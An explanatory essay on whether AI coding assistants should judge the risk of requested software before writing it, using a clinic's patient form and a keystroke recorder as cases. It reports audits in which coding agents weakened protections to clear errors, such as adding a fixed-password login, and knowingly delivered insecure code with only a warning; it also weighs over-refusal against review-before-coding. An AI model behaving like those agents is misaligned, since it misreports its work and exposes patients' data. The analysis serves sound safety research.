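# Should coding assistants assess the risk of software before they write it?

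## What it means to flag software before it is written

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes software from instructions in ordinary language. In 2026 these assistants build whole applications, often for people who cannot read the code. This has raised the question of whether an assistant should judge how risky the requested software is before writing it. Request-time assessment means judging that risk from the user's request, before any code exists. Escalation means passing a request to a human reviewer, who decides whether and how the work continues.

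A clinic receptionist who cannot program might ask a coding assistant for a web form that stores patients' medical histories, and a manager might ask for a program that records keystrokes on staff laptops.

Both are plausible. *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes an appointment at a medical practice where someone had watched a video about how easily anyone can now build software. The practice had a coding agent make a patient management system, imported all its existing patient data and published the result on the internet. Doctors build such software too. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) reports on a cardiologist who built a working patient app in a week and then wrote in NEJM AI about everything the demo had left out.

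Meta announced in April 2026 that it would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on its US employees' work computers to train AI agents (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, 2026). After staff objected, it added limits such as 30-minute breaks from the recording (Arnet, *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, 2026). According to Arnet, almost 80% of US firms use some kind of employee monitoring.

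### From request to release

When given a description, a current assistant reads any existing files and may write a plan. It then creates and edits files, runs commands (to install ready-made components or run tests, for example) and, in many products, puts the finished application online. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, says that many developers leave "auto-accept" on, so the agent acts with all of the developer's permissions and hardly any supervision.

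How much a human sees along the way depends on the settings. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude Code, offers a plan mode in which, for most sessions, the assistant cannot edit anything until the user approves its plan. In manual mode, the assistant asks permission before most edits and commands. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions, a safety classifier (a separate AI model) reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to follow hostile instructions hidden in something the assistant read. None of these conditions covers whether a clinic should keep medical histories in a home-made form. If a health organisation has applied the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. But manual mode only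 returns the decision to the user, and the receptionist cannot judge whether a plan is good.

Someone could check the risk at four points along this path:

- At the request, only the user's words exist. Stopping here wastes no work, but the checker has very little to go on.
- At the plan, the checker can also see what data the application will hold, which outside services it will use and whether anyone has to log in.
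- At the finished change, there is code to examine. Code scanning, the automated search of finished code for known kinds of flaw, belongs here, and so does the human owner whom OWASP wants for every change an AI makes.
- At release, the application is about to meet real users. Mistakes get much more expensive after this, since, as Microsoft points out in *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, restoring the old files does not reverse a deployment.

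The best data on when flaws enter AI-written software comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). ("Vibe coding" is the popular name for building software by description alone.) The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, audited 200 of those that were live on the internet, and found 1,186 exploitable vulnerabilities. They then traced each one to a stage of the work. When their categories are added up, about 15% arose while the user was giving instructions and the agent was planning, 57% while the agent was writing the code, 18% during the later rounds of testing and fixing, and 10% at deployment.

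A check at the request might prevent more than 15% of flaws. By far the largest group, 658 of the 1,186, involves what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are requirements that safe software has to meet but the user never mentioned, such as having the server check who is asking for a record. An assistant that reads "patients' medical histories" in a request can infer that such a check will be necessary, though it can't yet know whether the code will leave it out. Other flaws can't be foreseen from the request at all. In 100 cases the agent weakened a protection to get rid of an error, once by adding a login route with a fixed password because the real login was failing.

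Request-time assessment also differs from rating the assistant itself, which several risk frameworks do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an AI agent on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the systems it can reach and how easily someone can undo its actions. A top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier. The tier helps a company decide which assistant to allow and with what permissions. But whether the user asks for a patient database or a page showing a lunch menu, the assistant's tier stays the same.

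### Misuse risk and accidental risk

Misuse risk is the chance that the user, or anyone else who gets the software, will deliberately harm others with it. Accidental risk is the chance that software built in good faith will harm people through a flaw or bad design. The receptionist's form is a clear example of accidental risk. The manager's program could be misused, but it also carries accidental risk, because a log of everything the staff type will contain their passwords and someone could leave the log exposed.

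The same coding tools can produce both apps that accidentally expose private data and sites designed for fraud. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. By the firm's count, about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, including a hospital's app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Red Access also found phishing sites, made with Lovable, that imitated Bank of America and FedEx. The companies disputed parts of these findings. Replit and Base44 said that a public app is not in itself a security failure, because users choose whether to make their apps public, and Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate. Axios independently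 confirmed that several of the apps were exposed.

Evidence about misuse reveals little about accidents, and vice versa, partly because researchers measure the two so differently. They typically study misuse by writing malicious requests and counting how often a model refuses, and accidents by looking for vulnerabilities in software that people built in good faith. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious requests, cites as typical a request for a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) that saves its log to disk. A model could refuse every such request and still write the clinic's form with no access control. Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications they audited, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the builders meant harm.

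Even within misuse, a model's refusal rate for one kind of request can be a poor guide to its rate for another. The review cites an unpublished test of thirteen coding models by the same researchers, in which the models nearly always refused to explain something harmful but were more willing to write the program that does it. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. If the refusal rate for explaining a keylogger doesn't reliably predict the rate for writing one, it probably doesn't predict how a model handles medical forms that leak data either.

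A more basic reason is that misuse depends on a person's purpose, which they can lie about. The receptionist has nothing to hide and will readily say that the form is for medical histories, but doesn't know why this matters. A question from the assistant may therefore help a lot at the clinic but do very little against a determined liar. The remedies also differ, because improving the code makes the clinic's patients safer but would only make a keylogger more useful to an abusive manager.

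The manager's request is hard for a different reason. The software is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. UK employers may lawfully record keystrokes, but *Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists the practice as an example of high-risk processing. Before starting, the employer must therefore carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people affected. The employer must also tell the staff, except in exceptional cases such as a suspected crime. US employers face few federal limits on monitoring, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training*. Whether monitoring is acceptable or amounts to spying thus depends mostly on where the laptops are, whether the staff know and what the manager wants the logs for. The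 one-line request includes none of this information, and it asks for a keylogger, the same kind of program as in the review's example of a malicious request.

### What the assistant can do about a risky request

From mildest to most severe, there are six possible responses. The assistant can:

1. proceed as asked;
2. advise, for instance by building the clinic's form and adding a warning that medical data needs a login and access controls;
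3. ask a question before starting, such as whether the staff know about the keystroke recorder;
4. fall back, which means handing the request to a less capable model;
5. hold the request for review, which is escalation;
6. refuse, as OpenAI trains its models to do when someone asks for help with stealing credentials.

This ranking is by how much each response gets in the user's way, which is a poor proxy for how much harm it prevents. Fallback shows this best. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on an individual's blog, describes how OpenAI's coding tool sent requests that looked like suspicious hacking activity to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, and showed the user a notice. That makes sense against misuse. For the receptionist it would be backwards, because a weaker model is likely to write a less secure form. Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the situations in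 which an agent had introduced a vulnerability, then ran each one three times under several configurations. Their mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna did so in 39.5%. (The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, at 26.2%, was no improvement on Terra.)

Advice doesn't always prevent insecure code. Across all configurations, the flaw came back in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or recommendation instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues conclude that an unresolved risk should block the work, which goes further than a warning. This doesn't require a human reviewer, since the assistant could be required to fix the problem before it finishes.

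### Who the reviewer would be

"Human review" can mean at least three quite different arrangements.

The provider's own staff could do the review. They know the model and can spot patterns across many users, but they know nothing about the clinic. Providers already do some human review for cybersecurity work. OpenAI, for example, examines applications for its less restricted access and does not approve them automatically. But its staff vet a person or an organisation once, which would be a different job from vetting each piece of software.

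The employer's security team knows the business and can often fix the problem as well as spot it. A small clinic probably has no such team. Even where one exists, it may never hear of the project. Red Access found the exposed apps while researching "shadow AI", employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. It is also awkward to ask an employer's own team to rule on what the employer wants to do to its staff.

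An outside expert, such as a privacy lawyer or a specialist in medical software, would be more independent but would presumably cost more and take longer. UK data protection law already has similar requirements. If the impact assessment for the keystroke recorder shows a high risk that the employer cannot reduce, the employer must consult the ICO before going ahead. An employer that has a data protection officer must also seek and record that officer's independent advice before deciding. These duties fall on the employer and do not stop an assistant from writing the program in the meantime.

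### Ways of being wrong

A false positive is a harmless request that the assistant flags as risky, and a missed case is a risky request that it lets through. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current safeguards produce both errors, blocking legitimate defensive work and letting malicious requests through when the user disguises the intent.

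Precision is the share of flagged requests that are risky. When precision is low, reviewers spend most of their time on harmless requests. The base rate is the share of all requests that are risky. It limits precision because, when risky requests are rare, even a careful check will flag many harmless ones for each risky one it catches.

Both numbers depend on what counts as risky. If any exploitable flaw counts, the base rate for live applications may be around 91%, and an assistant could reach high precision by flagging everything, though its flags would be useless. The base rate is presumably far lower if only deliberate harm counts. The 91% also describes only applications that people had put online, and only about 11% of the 9,041 applications that Deng and colleagues collected had a working public address. When it receives the request, the assistant often cannot know whether the receptionist's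 form will ever hold a real patient's history.

### Four positions

People who have considered the problem disagree about which check matters most:

- The assistant should assess each request and send the risky ones to a human reviewer before it writes any code.
- The assistant should write what the user asked for and state its concerns plainly, leaving the decision to the user.
- Toolmakers should rely on secure defaults, settings that are safe unless a developer deliberately changes them, so that the safety of the clinic's form never hangs on anyone's reading of the receptionist's request.
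- Providers should block a narrow class of dangerous requests and relax the block for people whose identity and purpose they have verified, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for cybersecurity.

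## The case for review before any code is written

The first position is that AI assistants should follow an old rule of security engineering and settle what safe software must do before anyone writes it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites the US government's Secure Software Development Framework, under which organisations define their security requirements and then design the software to meet them. Supporters of early review argue that coding assistants make this rule more important.

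Supporters of early review argue that a design flaw is easiest to fix before any code is written. If a clinic decides before building its online patient form that only the treating doctor may open a patient's history, it can add that rule to the design in one sentence. Once the form is in use, adding the rule means changing every page that touches a record, and perhaps telling patients that strangers have read their histories.

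They also argue that people who cannot program don't know what to ask for. Deng and colleagues describe a mismatch between responsibility and capability. Agents do most of the design and coding, but many still leave the user responsible for design quality, security review and maintenance. In a conventional software team, a colleague might catch a missing login at a requirements check, in code review or just before release, but the receptionist has no colleagues to do this.

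Finally, code now arrives faster than anyone reads it. In Deng and colleagues' collection, the median application had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from the first saved change to the last was 8.4 days. Computer Weekly's *AWS targets vulnerable code with security agent* (2025) describes a widening gap between how often firms release software and how much of it their security teams can check. Udinmwen's *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (2026) reports that about a third of security chiefs still rely on people reading the code before launch. A request is usually a few sentences long, so a reviewer can at least read all of it, though reviewers might not keep up with the number of requests.

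This argument applies mainly to accidental risk, because it depends on the user describing the software honestly and wanting it to be safe.

### How firms review designs today

Many firms already examine software before they build it, usually through threat modelling. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) defines this as a family of structured, repeatable processes for making rational decisions about security. A team lists what could go wrong and which safeguards are missing, then decides what to deal with first.

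Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle assigns security tasks to each stage of a project and makes threat modelling part of the design stage. Microsoft engineers also devised STRIDE, a widely used checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. For the clinic's form, these would be spoofing (posing as the receptionist), tampering (altering a patient's list of allergies), repudiation (denying having opened a record), information disclosure (reading a neighbour's history), denial of service (knocking the form offline) and elevation of privilege (turning an ordinary patient's account into an administrator's).

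Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, starts with a meeting of about 30 minutes, described in its guide *Rapid Risk Assessment*. A trained risk analyst questions one or two people who know the planned service. Mozilla recommends holding the first meeting while the service is still being designed.

The workplace chat company Slack replaced the meeting with a web questionnaire called goSDL. Slack's *Moving Fast and Securing Things* explains that the company was releasing code about 100 times a day and its engineering staff were growing faster than its security team. A developer with a new feature answered some simple questions, which gave an initial risk rating. The developer then ticked the components the feature would use, and goSDL produced a matching checklist. It also opened a task for the security team, with the design documents and the names of the people involved. The rating helped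 determine how closely the security team got involved.

Slack was pleased that the number of valid bug reports it received each month from outside researchers, whom it pays for finding bugs, stayed fairly constant while the number of new features rose. Slack acknowledges that other factors were involved, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of this was due to the questionnaire. The company archived the tool's public code in November 2025, according to the project page for Slack's *goSDL*.

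The newest reviewers are AI systems themselves. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a preview of its Security Agent in December 2025, and AWS's *Document history* dates the threat modelling feature, also a preview, to June 2026. The agent reads design documents, source code or both. It then produces an overview of the system and a list of threats, sorted by STRIDE category, each with a severity rating and a recommendation. AWS also offers it as a plugin for Claude Code, so a developer can ask for a threat model from inside the coding assistant. It can only work before coding if someone has written a design document, however, and the receptionist's one-line request isn't one. (The assistant's own plan might serve.)

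These are good precedents for assessing software early, but weaker ones for stopping work until a human approves. Slack designed its process to avoid blocking developers. Teams had to complete the checklist before launch, but they worked through it while they were building, and SecurityWeek's *Slack Releases Open Source Secure Development Lifecycle Tool* describes goSDL as meant for the middle or near the end of the work. Mozilla keeps its full security review for projects rated high risk, and its *Security/Lightweight security process* still aims to keep the wait for a review from delaying shipping. An assistant that made the receptionist wait for a reviewer would be stricter than either company was with its own engineers. Supporters of that wait could reply that the engineers had expertise the receptionist lacks.

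### Mozilla's questions for the clinic's form

Suppose an analyst takes the receptionist through Mozilla's questions before the assistant writes anything.

1. **Owner (one minute).** The analyst asks who would decide to switch the form off in an emergency, because Mozilla treats that person as the owner. If nobody at the clinic knows, the first minute has already turned up a problem.
2. **Purpose (five minutes).** The receptionist explains what the form does, and the analyst repeats it back until they agree. Patients will type in their conditions, medicines and allergies at home, and staff will read the answers before the appointment.
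3. **Data (five to ten minutes).** They list everything the form will store or merely have access to, and classify each item by how confidential it is. The list includes names, phone numbers, medical histories and staff passwords. If the form will look up bookings, the appointment calendar goes on it too.
4. **Worst cases (five to ten minutes).** The analyst asks what would happen if all the data became public, if it were wrong, and if the form or its data disappeared. Each answer gets an impact level from low to maximum.
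5. **Recommendations (five minutes).** The analyst suggests improvements. Mozilla's prompts include access control, logging and a plan for handling incidents.

The fourth step largely decides the result. On Mozilla's scale, an incident that reaches the mainstream news has maximum impact, and a clinic that published its patients' histories could easily make the news. An outage that forced the whole clinic back to paper for most of a day would have only medium impact.

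Wrong data is harder to rate with Mozilla's questionnaire, which covers only reputation, productivity and money. An allergy missing from a patient's record could lead to injury, but the rating scale has no entry for physical harm. A coding assistant that used the questionnaire would have to add one.

One high or maximum impact is enough for the analyst to propose a full threat model and a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break in. Under Mozilla's *Standard Levels*, people must at least discuss a maximum risk and rarely accept it as it stands. The half-hour meeting would therefore end with the analyst recommending more expertise, which is roughly escalation.

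Mozilla tells analysts not to spend much time on how likely an attack is or how well the planned protections work, because likelihood is very hard to assess and discussions of controls take too long. This approach also suits a coding assistant assessing a request before it writes any code. If the request mentions medical histories, the assistant can infer a lot about how bad a leak would be but almost nothing about whether the code will have a vulnerability.

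Mozilla also wants participants to have some technical knowledge and to try to bring a diagram of how data moves through the service. The receptionist can't do that, but could answer nearly all of the questions above, and the assistant could ask them without a reviewer. A human analyst would also judge the answers, for example to decide whether a login is enough or the clinic should buy an existing product.

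### What rating the form would get

The TrustX framework from Liu and colleagues rates AI agents, so it applies to the clinic's form only by analogy. It scores each of twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. Regulated data, which includes medical records, scores 3 for data sensitivity, and that score alone would put the form in Tier 3, the highest. If the form scored 1 on everything else, its total would be 14 and its average 1.17. Medium risk starts at 1.5, so the form would be low risk if only the average counted. Liu and colleagues let one such score set the tier so that low scores on other dimensions could not hide a serious risk.

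Tier 3 controls are demanding for a small clinic. They include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the organisation's board may have to approve the system. The rule also puts too much software in Tier 3. Anything public-facing scores 3 for "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, so on a literal reading even a web page with a lunch menu would be included. Liu and colleagues expect the complaint that they are too restrictive, and answer that early warnings give developers time to build protections. That is a reasonable defence of strict controls on medical histories, but it hardly justifies the same controls on a lunch menu.

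Farinha wrote an open-source security manual and used it in the experiments described below. Its scheme fits better because it rates applications. An organisation scores each application for exposure, sensitive data and impact, and the combined scores place it at one of three levels. The clinic's form would presumably reach the top level and the lunch menu the bottom one. At the upper two levels, a security engineer must formally approve the rating. This resembles escalation, though the engineer approves the classification and not the software. Along with a warning, the builder gets a list of the security requirements that the code must meet at its level.

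### What goes wrong without review

The audit by Deng and colleagues shows what happens when people publish AI-written applications with little or no review. The researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind, and found 74,800 projects. They discarded those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not really applications. They then kept only projects that an AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. Of the 9,041 left, 984 were web applications that anyone could reach online, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

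Two AI auditing agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates and flaws that a human had introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, sending a harmless probe to the live site where possible, and 1,287 remained. Finally, two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

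Of the flaws found, 18% were rated critical and another 47% high. Applications with at least one flaw had a median of six. The most common kind, broken access control, lets people see or do things they shouldn't be able to, and it affected 64% of the applications. One of these was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

The count is probably about right, since two outside security researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier results and found nothing the first process had missed. But the study has no matched group of human-written applications, so it can't show that AI made things worse. It also covers only open-source projects, and nobody knows how many of the builders could program.

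The study by Deng and colleagues does offer some support for the claim that users don't know what to ask for. Only nine flaws came from unsafe instructions, compared with 658 in which the user never mentioned a necessary protection. Nine is an undercount, because the researchers could identify an unsafe instruction only if it had survived in the project's files, but the gap is so wide that omissions very likely matter more.

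### Telling the model to think about security first

One form of early review takes less effort because it doesn't involve a human. The model gets a reminder about security, or a list of likely weaknesses, before it starts coding.

Adding a few words to a request can sometimes prevent a flaw. Deng and colleagues reran tasks that had originally produced one. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs, but this fell to 11.0% when the request also said that the result should be ready for production. Giving the agent a ready-made set of security instructions worked about as well (11.9%). Asking it to review its own changes barely helped (23.8%), and a detailed request full of technical instructions made the flaw much more common (45.7%), apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement. So the receptionist may not need to learn what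 to ask, since the assistant could treat every request as one for production software.

These reruns measured only whether the flaw came back. Other experiments also measured whether the software still worked, which matters because a program can avoid security flaws by doing nothing.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. Human programmers had once built each feature with a security flaw that they later fixed. A coding agent saw only the request, and hidden tests checked whether its version worked and whether it was secure. In one variant, the agent first picked the likely weaknesses from a list, and in another, the researchers told it which weakness the tests would check for.

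*BaxBench* (2025) has 28 scenarios in which a model must write the server side of a web application. The evaluators run the code and attack it with real exploits. Farinha used these scenarios to test a more systematic kind of preparation. Software selected security requirements from the manual using only the task description, and the model received them before coding. Farinha also ran 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge.

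| Experiment | What the model had before coding | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet (Zhao and colleagues) | General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| | Its own list of likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| | The weakness being tested | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 (Farinha) | No security advice | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| | Selected requirements | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
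| | The weaknesses being tested | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| DualGauge, Claude Opus 4.7 (Farinha) | No security advice | 25 of 59 | 20% (12 of 59) |
| | Selected requirements | 20 of 59 | 31% (18 of 59) |

In all three experiments, preparing for security increased the number of solutions that were both working and secure, but it usually broke some that would otherwise have worked. The net gains were small, and neither of Farinha's was statistically significant. When Farinha repeated the BaxBench test with a full coding agent, the number of working and secure solutions fell from 16 to 15 in one version and from 18 to 16 in another.

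Some of the code that failed the tests was arguably better. Of the six BaxBench applications that failed only when the model had the requirements, four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to register with "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key was too short. A clinic would want both safeguards. The other two applications had real bugs, including a validator that rejected every valid input. Farinha sorted the failures after seeing the results, so the split deserves some caution.

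In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) describe a function that stores users' language preferences. A model given security advice wrote a version that blocked an attack but also rejected ordinary lists of languages. To prevent this, they have one agent write tests for both functionality and security before another writes any code, and they keep a repair only if it improves one without harming the other. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of solutions were working and secure, and this approach beat Claude Code with a security-focused prompt by 6.2%. However, the tasks were much smaller than a clinic's application.

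*MACGen* (2026), which splits the work among agents for planning, security analysis, coding and refinement, also reports gains in both function and security. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that risk analysis improved security on BaxBench, with a modest drop in working code. A different test showed that, at least for weaker models, the risks named need to be relevant to the task. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote C++ after an analysis of the task's risks, 94.4% of its code was safe, compared with 14.1% in a control condition where the researchers gave it randomly chosen weaknesses instead.

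Picking the right risks is hard. In SusVibes, the agent chose an average of 7.2 kinds of weakness per task, though the average task had only 1.1. Even in the runs that ended with working, secure code, it missed a third of the kinds the tasks actually had.

Training may also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained agents partly on planning for security, and the share of solutions passing the security tests rose by 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes and 7.1 on BaxBench, even for kinds of weakness absent from the training. Better general models alone have not closed the gap between working code and secure code. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code*, from Endor Labs, which sells security tools, reports that this combination produced working code for 82.6% of the tasks in a SusVibes-based test, but code that both worked and was secure for only 19.6%. The highest security score was 29%, from Claude Fable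 5 in the coding tool Cursor.

The experiments support assessing risk before coding, but no human reviewed the requests in any of them, so they don't show that a reviewer would add anything. The BaxBench results in the table give a rough idea of how much a very good reviewer could add. When the prompt named exactly the weaknesses that the tests would check, 23 of the 28 applications were working and secure, five more than with the automatically selected requirements. That is close to the best case, because a real reviewer would have to choose requirements without knowing what the tests check, as the software did.

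### Do late fixes really cost more?

The evidence that flaws get much harder to fix over time is weaker than the claim's popularity in software engineering suggests. Menzies and colleagues tested the claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), using records from many real projects. They compared the effort teams spent resolving issues soon after introducing them with the effort teams spent resolving issues in later phases. The later fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

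AI assistants probably weaken the claim further. An assistant can rewrite a login page in minutes, so throwing away a bad first version wastes far less work than it did when a programmer had spent a week on it. If wasted work were the only concern, the clinic could reasonably build first and review afterwards.

Defenders of early review can reply that the labour of fixing a problem is the wrong measure, because once strangers have copied the patients' histories, repairing the form doesn't make them private again. The study also compared issues that a team had noticed and resolved, but the clinic may have nobody who would notice a problem.

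Late fixes can also be incomplete. Deng and colleagues attribute 110 of the flaws they found to a protection that the agent applied in only part of an application. About two thirds of the 110 were critical or high in severity. In one case, the agent added an access check for new functions but left 11 older ones open. If it had identified from the start that every function needed the check, it might have included it in all of them, though agents also left out existing protections when they added new code.

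I think this reply succeeds against the narrow point about cost, but it changes what the argument supports.

If the risk check waits until release, the assistant may not be involved by then. If the receptionist copies the finished files to another company's server, the original request may have been the assistant's only chance to raise the risk. A check at release would still protect patients, because it would come before their real data goes into the form, which nobody can undo. The reviewer could also look at the code as well as the request, and wouldn't have to review the many applications that never go live.

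## The case for writing the code and stating the concern

The second position is that a coding assistant should behave like a good engineer working for a client. The engineer says what is wrong with the plan, proposes a safer version and then does the work, but the client makes the decisions. When the receptionist asks for a patient form, the assistant explains the danger and builds the form without waiting for a reviewer.

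Anthropic and OpenAI both lean towards this position, with limits, in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The models don't always behave as these documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

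### The cost of not helping

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the risks of Claude refusing too much or being too cautious are as real to Anthropic as the risks of it doing harm. Some of the harms of excessive caution are direct, such as a legitimate business task that nobody completes. Others are indirect, including damage to Anthropic's reputation and to the case that an AI can be both safe and useful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as the constitution describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success.

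The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. If the assistant refuses to write the receptionist's form, the clinic still has to collect medical histories. It might leave paper forms on the front desk, ask patients to email their answers, or try another assistant. It's fair to compare the form with whatever the clinic would do instead. Sometimes the form is the worse option, because an open database exposes every patient rather than just the one whose paper form was left out.

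Askell and colleagues also list habits that would make Claude annoying and less useful, including refusing because of very unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, assuming bad intent, lecturing, and asking more questions than a simple task requires. Another is delivering a watered-down version of the work without telling the user. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must tell the user that it isn't helping with that part. An assistant that objected to the keystroke recorder could not give the manager a broken one without saying so.

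In the constitution's coding example, Claude is expected to act very much like the good engineer. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. If it notices other bugs while doing so, it should point them out but doesn't have to fix them.

But this deference covers only decisions within the user's "own life and purview". When a client's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The receptionist can choose the form's layout, its questions and perhaps its database, but whether strangers can read the patients' answers seems more like a matter for the safety codes.

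### Imagining a thousand senders

Claude can decide how to answer a borderline request by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. It will treat them all in much the same way, so its answer works more like a policy than an individual choice. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from it. Claude should probably answer, but be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

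Whether to help depends on how much harm or good the code could do, as well as on how many of the people asking for it mean harm. Askell and colleagues would have Claude decline some tasks even if only one requester in a million could use the result to hurt people, and carry out others even if most requesters had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. If one requester in 1,000 is malicious, refusing everyone makes sense only if helping that person would do more harm than helping the other 999 combined would do good.

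A keystroke recorder probably doesn't reach that threshold if one requester in 1,000 would misuse it, since an abusive manager can buy monitoring software anyway. If 300 of the 1,000 wanted to spy on a partner or a colleague, the answer would be much less clear. The assistant can't learn from this exercise which number is closer to the truth.

Thinking about policy is more revealing for the clinic, where nearly all of the 1,000 receptionists mean well but know equally little about security. If access control were broken as often as in Deng and colleagues' audit, an assistant that only followed instructions would produce about 640 unsafe forms. A warning would help only the receptionists who understood and acted on it. Building access control into every form would protect the other receptionists' patients too, so thinking about policy favours that over giving a warning.

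Askell and colleagues also list what should affect the weight of a possible harm. Applied to the two requests, their factors might come out like this:

| Factor | Clinic's form | Keystroke recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High without access control | Depends on the manager's purpose |
| What happens without the assistant | Paper, email or another assistant | The manager buys a monitoring product |
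| Severity and reversibility | Nobody can make a leaked history private again | Staff can change leaked passwords, but not take back private messages |
| Breadth | Every patient | Everyone with a monitored laptop |
| Directness | The assistant writes the flaw itself | The manager decides how to use the logs |
| Consent | The patients don't know about the risk | The staff may not know about the recorder |
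| Responsibility | Nobody has deceived the assistant | A manager who lies takes on part of it |
| Vulnerability | Some patients are seriously ill | Staff depend on the manager for their jobs |

The row on directness implies, slightly surprisingly, that an innocent request might leave the assistant more to answer for than a suspicious one. Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things that nobody asked it to do, and they consider direct harm worse than harm that somebody else freely commits with its help. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The receptionist never asked for a form that anyone can read, so the missing check would be the assistant's own doing.

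Askell and colleagues add that Claude needn't act as the last line of defence against misuse, because it can rely on Anthropic and the companies that build products with Claude to have independent protections, such as a safety classifier that overrides the model's own judgement. They accept that Claude will sometimes do something mildly harmful as a result of relying on these protections.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. A provider might notice an account that keeps asking for spying tools, but it is much less likely to notice that one clinic's form has no working login.

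### How far a model may guess what the user wants

The revised Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. However, a model with good judgement may start making decisions for the user.

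Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's guidance that its model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked. The model can raise these and help the user reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the model should warn people when they are being idiots, and then let them be idiots. OpenAI's reasoning is that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

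If GPT expects that a user might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives when needed.

In the clinic case, safety and autonomy conflict much less than they seem to. Anyone who asks for a medical history form presumably wants to keep strangers from reading the answers, even if they never mention it, so an assistant that adds a login is doing what the receptionist wants. Most of the flaws found in Deng and colleagues' audit came from unstated requirements like this one. Few of the users would have objected to the protection, and there is a real conflict only when a user refuses it.

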